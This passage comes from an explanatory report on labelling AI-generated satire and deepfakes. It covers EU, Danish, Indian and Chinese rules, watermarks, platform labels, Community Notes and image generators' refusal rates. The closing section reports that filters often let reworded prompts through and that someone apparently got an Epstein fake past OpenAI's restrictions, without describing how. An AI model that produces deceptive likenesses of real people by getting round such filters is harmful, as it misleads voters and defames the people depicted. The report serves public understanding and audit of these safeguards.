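The wording is the same for both because the label indicates only whether the content is artificial. The drafters state that it is not meant to indicate how trustworthy the content is. It also doesn't identify the content as a joke, whereas California's clumsier sentence did.

Some of the notices in earlier cases would fail even the lighter standard. Phone users had to tap twice to find the disclaimer on the fake Jon Ossoff, the Malia Obama picture relied on a notice in the account's profile, and Ken Paxton's video of John Cornyn dancing disclosed the AI only at the end. The code does list end credits as an example of an acceptable place for the disclosure in satire, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule that disclosure must come no later than the first exposure, unless viewers also had some earlier notice.

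The lighter rule makes it easier for satirical deepfakes to lose their context, which they depend on more than other deepfakes do. For ordinary deepfakes, the drafters wanted the label inside the picture and repeated during a video, partly because people take screenshots and clip fragments. Satirists may put the label next to the picture instead, where a crop or re-upload will remove it. They can still choose to put it inside the picture, as Tarmac Tatler could by painting the letters "AI" on the road sign beside the minister's helicopter, though someone could crop the sign out.

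### One video at three points

Suppose Tarmac Tatler is based in an EU country and releases a short video of the minister stepping out of the helicopter. It made the video in October 2026, so the new rule applies.

If the person behind Tarmac Tatler regularly earns money from the account, they are a deployer and must disclose the use of AI. The potholes, the helicopter and the date 2094 are fair grounds for calling the post evident satire. The caption "AI-made satire" may then be enough if everyone can see it without tapping, although a separate "AI" icon would be safer.

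A person who makes these videos as an unpaid hobby does not have to disclose that they are synthetic. The Act exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the European Commission explicitly includes individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Audience size alone makes no difference, so a freelance comedian must label a video with fifty views, while a hobbyist need not label one with five million. A volunteer who makes a video on a party's behalf is not exempt, because the party's duty to disclose covers the video.

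The cousin downloads the video and posts it to the town forum without the caption. The cousin has no duty to disclose, for two separate reasons. The post is personal, and the cousin didn't use AI to make the video, so the cousin isn't a deployer. The same is true of any person or company that only passes on deepfakes made by others. Tarmac Tatler isn't responsible for the copy either, because deployers don't have to anticipate third parties sharing a video beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee.

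An opposition party finds the video on the forum and posts it on its official account, with a sentence about the minister's contempt for motorists. The party is a professional body, but it has only distributed a video that somebody else generated. Under the guidelines, it is "encouraged" to tell viewers about the AI but has no duty under the Act to do so. That would change if the party used AI to alter the video, for example by giving the minister words to say. Adding a misleading caption by hand would not make the party a deployer, although it might break other laws, such as those on defamation or political advertising.

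| | Uses AI to make the video? | Acts professionally? | Must disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmac Tatler, earning money | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the lighter label if the satire is evident |
| Tarmac Tatler, as a hobby | Yes | No | No |
| The cousin | No | No | No |
| The party, reposting | No | Yes | No |
| The party, after altering the video with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exemption for personal use therefore explains only part of the gap. If the EU abolished it, a hobbyist would have to label the original, but the cousin and the party could still post their copies without a label, so the voters on the forum would be no better informed. To inform those voters, the law would need to impose a duty on people who share deepfakes, which would be difficult because many of them don't know what they are sharing.

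The Act does little to stop people from removing labels. Companies that sign the code must prohibit users from intentionally removing the hidden metadata, but this is a contract term and doesn't mention the visible label. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominently marking realistic fakes as one measure the largest platforms may take to reduce risks. That measure covers fakes made with any tool, not just AI.

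### Denmark: consent instead of disclosure

Denmark's government has proposed giving people a right over realistic digital imitations of their faces, voices and other characteristics. Under the first draft, others would need a person's consent to make such an imitation available to the public, and the protection would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). People could use the Digital Services Act to have unauthorised imitations taken down.

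Under this draft rule, a deepfake would be unlawful without the consent of the person shown, even if it were prominently labelled "AI", because the rule is meant to protect that person rather than to keep viewers from being misled.

Denmark's draft law has a broader exception for satire than the AI Act. The right it creates would not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. According to the EU's intellectual property advice service, IP Helpdesk (2026), the exception would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Satire would not have to be evident, and the Danish law would not require a label. A deadpan parody could therefore be lawful under the Danish exception but still need the AI Act's full label if its maker is a professional.

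Copies are harder to classify. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, Denmark's culture ministry would consider a caricature's content and the context in which it appears. Tarmac Tatler's post might then be protected satire, while the party's version, presented as a true account of the minister's journey, might count as misinformation. However, a false belief about one helicopter trip is unlikely to seriously endanger anyone.

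The draft was due to become law on 1 July 2026. Instead, the government introduced a bill in October (Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026)). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year. Somebody had turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)).

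### India and China: labels that follow the copy

India and China place more duties on platforms, so a label is more likely to survive a repost. India's government amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026. Large social media platforms must now ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the upload if it is. The rules cover realistic audio and pictures and exclude routine good-faith editing, but they have no general exception for satire. The cousin in the helicopter example would answer wrongly if they believed the video was real, and the label would then depend on the platform's check.

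China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. They require AI services to add visible and hidden labels, and users to declare any synthetic content they post, with no exemption for hobbyists or satirists. A service may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep records of the request for at least six months. Those records could be more dangerous to an anonymous satirist than the label. Chinese censors also remove much mockery of national leaders, labelled or not.

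The Chinese measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. The AI Act has no such rule, but the word "maliciously" limits the Chinese one. It would cover a political page that cut off a label to pass a joke off as news, but probably not the cousin, who wanted a picture that people could read on a phone.

| | Main requirement | Satire | A copy that has lost its label |
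|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Professional makers disclose the AI | Lighter label if evident | Sharers have no duty to restore it |
| Denmark's draft | The person shown must consent | Exempt, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Labels make no difference |
| India | Users declare synthetic content; large platforms check and label it | No general exception | The platform should label it again |
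| China | AI services, platforms and users label | No exception | Malicious removal is illegal |

### Objections to the European rule

Kyle Mann of The Babylon Bee has complained that labels ruin jokes. The EU's lighter rule addresses much of this complaint, because a two-letter label beside a video takes up little space and doesn't signal that a joke is coming.

But they reveal that the footage is artificial, and some jokes work only if viewers briefly believe it is real. The rule is hardest on deadpan satirists, because their work is the least likely to be "evident" and so the most likely to need a label in the picture itself. Viewers are also most likely to mistake this work for fact, which is a persuasive reason to label a fake news report, since viewers believe it because it resembles real ones. It is a less persuasive reason to label the work of an artist like Bill Posters, who preferred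 to give viewers no introduction.

EFF and the First Amendment Coalition argued in the Californian debate that parody deserves protection whether or not a particular person gets the joke. Under the European test, a satirist's treatment does depend on whether people get the joke, but the consequences are much milder. A satirist whose joke is too subtle can still publish but has to use a more prominent label, whereas California's AB 2839 exposed such a satirist to damages and a court order against the work.

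Officials would still have to judge humour, so Mann's question about who decides applies to them as much as to Facebook. The maximum fine of €15 million, or 3% of a larger company's worldwide turnover if that is more, could frighten people into using the full label for everything. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. If a freelance satirist counts as a small business and takes in €50,000 a year, they could be fined at most €1,500, which would be unpleasant but unlikely to end their career.

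A satirist who labels a video correctly could still face a complaint from the politician about the use of their likeness. The European Commission warns that the exception for satire does not excuse deployers from data protection or intellectual property law, and a recognisable face is personal data. EU data protection law requires member countries to make allowances for journalism and artistic expression, but they do this in different ways, and a video on the open internet can reach all of them.

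Labels can also weaken the serious point of a joke, because viewers may take "AI" as a judgment of the whole message. Participants seemed to do this in the experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The code's drafters tried to prevent this by defining the label as information about origin only, but viewers scrolling through a feed won't have read the definition. Satirists can reduce the risk by adding the word "satire", which the Act allows but does not require.

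## Watermarks, platform labels and Community Notes after a repost

European law now requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their tools produce. A copied picture usually loses its caption or platform label, but it keeps some of these marks. Fact-checkers can use them to show that AI made or altered a picture long after it was copied from the original post. The marks only identify where a picture came from, so they cannot show whether its maker was joking.

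### Marks on the picture and in the file

A visible mark is a logo or set of initials on the picture, such as the sparkle that Google's Gemini adds in a corner. Cropping can remove it. In February 2026, people shared a picture that supposedly showed a bearded Jeffrey Epstein, who died in 2019, walking through Tel Aviv. An X user posted two cropped versions and asked, "This is Epstein, isn't it?" Lead Stories later found the sparkle in the lower right corner of the full-size picture.

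People can also overlook a visible mark or not know what it means. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes a Facebook picture of Nigel Farage crouching beside a dog in a blue cape, one of 47 dogs he had supposedly rescued. The picture carried Gemini's sparkle, yet it drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions and over 4,000 comments, many from people who sounded impressed. The story was flattering fiction, not satire, but the sparkle would be just as easy to miss on a satirical image.

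*Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside the picture. The main standard for recording a picture's origin in metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls these records Content Credentials. An AI tool that follows the standard records what made the file and any edits the tool made. It then calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the record with a secret key. Checking software recalculates the code and tests the signature, so it can tell if somebody has changed the picture but kept the old record.

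Cameras and ordinary editing programs can also write Content Credentials, which Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares to a digital passport for both AI and non-AI content. The signature shows who vouches for the record, but it doesn't show that a caption is true.

Content Credentials are easy to lose by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the causes. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's credentials.

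A hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID alters an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, but in a pattern that a detector can recognise. A screenshot copies the pixels, usually including the pattern. When Snopes exposed a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell covered in tubes in a hospital bed, the watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A watermark carries less information than a signed record, so OpenAI continued to attach Content Credentials when it began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026.

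Hidden watermarks can also fail, because cropping leaves less of the pattern and compression discards fine detail. University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (2026) quotes forensics researcher Siwei Lyu as saying that the effect depends on how a company designs its watermark. In a Reuters test published by GDN Online, Meta's new detector recognised all 40 pictures that reporters made with Meta's image generator. After the reporters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, it missed 22 of them (55%). The test was small and did not cover SynthID.

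| Mark | What it can show | After a screenshot | After a crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo or initials | The tool or account it names | Stays if inside the frame | Goes if it was in the part removed |
| Content Credentials | The tool, the edits and who signed the record | Go | May go when software saves the new file |
| Hidden watermark | That a participating company's tool made or altered the picture | Usually stays | May become too weak to detect |

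If Tarmac Tatler made its helicopter picture with OpenAI's tools, the follower's screenshot would lose the Content Credentials but probably keep the watermark, which might also survive the cousin's crop. A member of the town forum who tested the picture could then learn that AI made it, but not that it began as a joke about potholes.

### Shabana Mahmood and Friedrich Merz

In September 2026 fact-checkers used hidden watermarks to identify fake pictures of two politicians. One seemed to show the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, in a green coat, with a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Palestinian identity, worn as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* reports that the image had a SynthID watermark, which showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools. Full Fact also found the likely source, an Associated Press photograph of Mahmood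 leaving 10 Downing Street on 10 February with her head uncovered.

The watermark did not show which parts of the picture were false. Full Fact needed the original photograph to establish that the scarf and coat had been added. Copies on Facebook also attributed to Mahmood the words "I put Islam first in everything I do", which a watermark could not help to check. Full Fact searched for the quotation and found no record of it, although in 2024 Mahmood had called faith "the absolute driver of everything that I do". Someone who learned only that the picture was synthetic could still have believed the quotation, which is fairly close to her 2024 remark.

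The other picture showed Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hugging Epstein. An X account posted it on 5 September and called Epstein one of Merz's "former buddies". Lead Stories traced it to posts from July. Those posts said the photograph came from a BlackRock investor day in New York on 17 June 2014, and the picture had a case number and a document number on it.

Those details made the claim easier to check. BlackRock had held the event, but Merz did not join the company until 2016. The numbers matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein files, where Merz's name appeared in a single document, about a forum he allegedly attended in 2008. Lead Stories then gave an early version of the picture to Gemini, which found Google's watermark.

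Neither fact-check identified who made the picture or found any sign of a joke. The Merz picture looks more like a hoax than a joke, because the invented case numbers imitate evidence and the July caption linked it to a real event. The scarf in Mahmood's picture might have begun as crude mockery, but we can't tell from the posts that Full Fact describes.

### What a detector can and cannot rule out

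To check these pictures, fact-checkers needed the detector from the company whose tools had made them. Gemini could recognise the Merz picture as AI-generated because it was made with Google's tools. Lead Stories needed OpenAI's detector for a similar fake, also with invented case numbers, that showed Ursula von der Leyen with Epstein.

On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website that checks for SynthID watermarks in pictures and video made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested it with a picture from Grok, which is not on that list. The site found no watermark and displayed a message that a partner's tool was unlikely to have made the picture, but that another company's might have. Novak expects some people to see that no watermark was found and conclude that a fake is real. OpenAI's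 detector gives no definite answer when it finds no marks, because pictures made with OpenAI's tools can lose them.

A positive result is much stronger evidence, but it can be wrong. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes a fault in Gemini that could have affected anyone comparing two files. Schenk uploaded an AI picture of a robot and a phone photograph of himself in the same chat, and Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. This happened in either order, and with video too. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

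In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector. This mistake is the reverse of the liar's dividend, since it could discredit a politician who posted a genuine photograph. But the evidence that the five images were genuine seems to come partly from the people who posted them.

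Chatbots may also add false details to a correct result. Novak made a picture of Ken Paxton, Donald Trump and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course. Gemini correctly reported that it was artificial, but then said that somebody had inserted Grimace into a real photograph of the two men taken in Florida in March 2024. Novak could not find such a photograph. A reader who trusted the explanation would have wrongly believed that the rest of the picture was real.

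### Why the first copy matters

Finding the earliest copy of an image can help show why someone made it. PolitiFact traced the Tel Aviv picture to a Reddit forum where users post "funny, hard AI images". Its maker had posted it there on 1 February and later confirmed using Gemini, adding, "I didn't think it would become so viral." The forum suggests that the maker meant to amuse people who already knew the picture was synthetic, which is all the sparkle watermark shows.

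Initials can also lead back to the first post, as "DFF" did with the pictures of Zohran Mamdani. Briceño (2026) found in *No, these aren’t real photos of Zohran Mamdani with his mother* that DFF posted them on 31 January. The same day, the actor Michael Rapaport shared one as fact, without the parody label, and commented "Yeah….read that again…."

Early copies are often sharper too, which helps when there is no watermark. In August 2025 a picture seemed to show European leaders waiting on chairs in a White House corridor. Full Fact's *Image of European leaders waiting in White House corridor isn’t real* (2025) pointed to visible mistakes, including a pair of legs with no body, but many copies were too low in quality for viewers to make out the faces. Genuine photographs from that day were better evidence, because they showed von der Leyen and Giorgia Meloni in trousers, while the picture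 showed them in skirts or dresses.

The earliest copy a fact-checker finds may not be the first, which could have appeared in a private group or on a page since deleted. The July posts about Merz are the oldest known, but they could in principle derive from an earlier joke.

### What the platforms label

Meta started labelling AI content on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024. It looks for the marks that AI tools leave in files and requires users to disclose realistic synthetic video and audio. The label first read "Made with AI", but photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed it to "AI info" that July. In September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited. A real photograph of a politician with a headscarf added by AI could fall into that group, even though the edit changes what people will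 think of the politician.

Meta adopted this approach after criticism from its Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds to review its moderation decisions. In February 2024 the Board considered a video edited without AI to make Joe Biden seem to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rules then prohibited only AI videos that made people appear to say things they had not said. The Board agreed that the video could stay up, but it called the policy incoherent and recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it.

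In a 2025 case about a probably manipulated recording from an election in Iraqi Kurdistan, the Board wanted Meta to label every copy of the recording. Labeling every copy would help people who see a reposted joke, but automatic matching also spreads mistakes. In a case the Board examined in 2022, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and software then removed copies from many accounts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won.

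Meta uses the same AI label for satire as for other content. Its hateful speech rules do make an exception for satire, which Meta published after the Oversight Board's 2021 decision to restore a satirical meme about Turkey's denial of the Armenian genocide.

X regulates humour mainly through its rules for accounts. Since April 2025 it has required parody accounts that portray someone else to put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of their names, where screenshots are more likely to include it. This rule does not clearly cover an account that posts fake pictures of Malia Obama under its own name. X's policy on misleading media allows memes and satire unless they cause significant confusion about whether the media is authentic. On a strict reading, Elon Musk's unlabelled repost of the Kamala Harris parody could have broken that policy even though Kohls's original did not.

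YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic content since March 2024. It usually puts the notice in the video's description, and adds a more prominent one on the video itself for subjects such as elections. Clearly unrealistic content needs no disclosure. TikTok also requires users to label realistic AI content, and reads Content Credentials to label some uploads automatically. It bans some fakes even when they are labeled, including those that falsely show public figures making political endorsements. A well-meaning satirist could easily break that rule, because false endorsements are a common joke.

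Some platforms miss the marks they look for. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, summarises a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the pictures and videos that the auditors had made with OpenAI's models, but other platforms had significant gaps. Platforms probably label copies less reliably, since undamaged marks should be the easiest to detect.

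### How a Community Note reaches a post

A Community Note can explain more than a label because people write it in their own words. On X, a registered contributor proposes a note and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since 2025 AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them. A simple majority is not enough to publish one. X's software estimates each rating as:

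predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*(rater) is how generous the rater usually is, and the two *f* terms represent viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. When people on one side praise a note and people on the other reject it, the model attributes the split to their viewpoints and *i*(note) stays low. It rises when both sides praise the note, because their viewpoints can't account for the agreement. In the basic version X has published, a note appears when *i*(note) reaches 0.40.

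NDTV quoted a Community Note on a picture of Mamdani that began, "The image is AI-generated and shows a nonexistent event." The rest of the note explained why Mamdani's age in the picture was wrong. The quoted text did not mention that the picture came from a parody account.

A Community Note stays attached when someone uses X's repost button, because the original post is still there. Contributors can also write a note about a picture itself, and X then tries to show it on other posts that contain the same picture. X designed the matching to avoid putting notes on the wrong pictures, so it misses some altered copies. The note is lost when someone shares the picture on Facebook or in a family group chat, unless they share a screenshot that includes the note.

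Slow approval limits how much notes reduce sharing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened. Many misleading posts never get a visible note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which contributors had proposed accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes to all users on 74% of them. The group chose the sample itself, so the percentage may not apply to X as a whole.

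Meta began testing a similar system in the United States in 2025 as it ended its fact-checking programme there. In Britain it still pays Full Fact to check posts. After Full Fact investigated the fake stories about Farage and other politicians, Meta removed six accounts, citing its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. By then Full Fact had recorded more than 380,000 reactions to over 100 posts.

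### What image generators refuse to make

AI companies can also block a picture before anyone posts it, but they have done so inconsistently. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (2025), Greene, Norton and Shapiro turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 requests for photographs. They sent all 400 to three image generators every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024.

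| Company | Requests blocked, of 7,200 | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17.0% | Rewrote requests to remove politicians' names |
| Stability AI | 14.8% | None found |
| StarryAI | 0% | None found |

OpenAI was much stricter than Stability AI, although their blocking rates were similar. OpenAI rewrote the requests it accepted, replacing the politician with an anonymous person, so that Tim Walz became "a Caucasian male politician". Only about 1% of the rewritten requests, or roughly 60 of the original 7,200, still contained a politician's name, and most of those kept only "Vance" as a first name.

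Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election. It then refused about 64% of requests, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets, and relaxed again two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no announced policy change that would explain this. When OpenAI blocked a request, it blocked a slightly reworded version only a quarter of the time. The requests came from news headlines, so the audit does not show how the filters treated jokes.

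In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. Its October 2025 usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about authenticity. Google's rules prohibit impersonating someone to deceive, but allow exceptions for artistic work. Both rules depend on how other people will interpret the picture.

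Image generators still differed in early 2026 in which requests they refused. AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026) describes a test in which NewsGuard asked for pictures of Epstein with five politicians. Grok produced all five. Gemini refused to show Trump but made realistic pictures of Emmanuel Macron, Keir Starmer, Benjamin Netanyahu and Volodymyr Zelensky. ChatGPT refused every request, with the explanation that it could not create scenes with real people that implied sexual abuse. Yet the fake of von der Leyen with Epstein that spread in September had OpenAI's watermark, so either the restriction had changed or somebody had found a request that it did not block.

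A ban on such pictures would have stopped the Merz hoax, but it would also have stopped DFF's parody of people who believe hoaxes. A generator cannot reliably tell the two apart, because it has to accept or refuse the request before anyone has written the caption.
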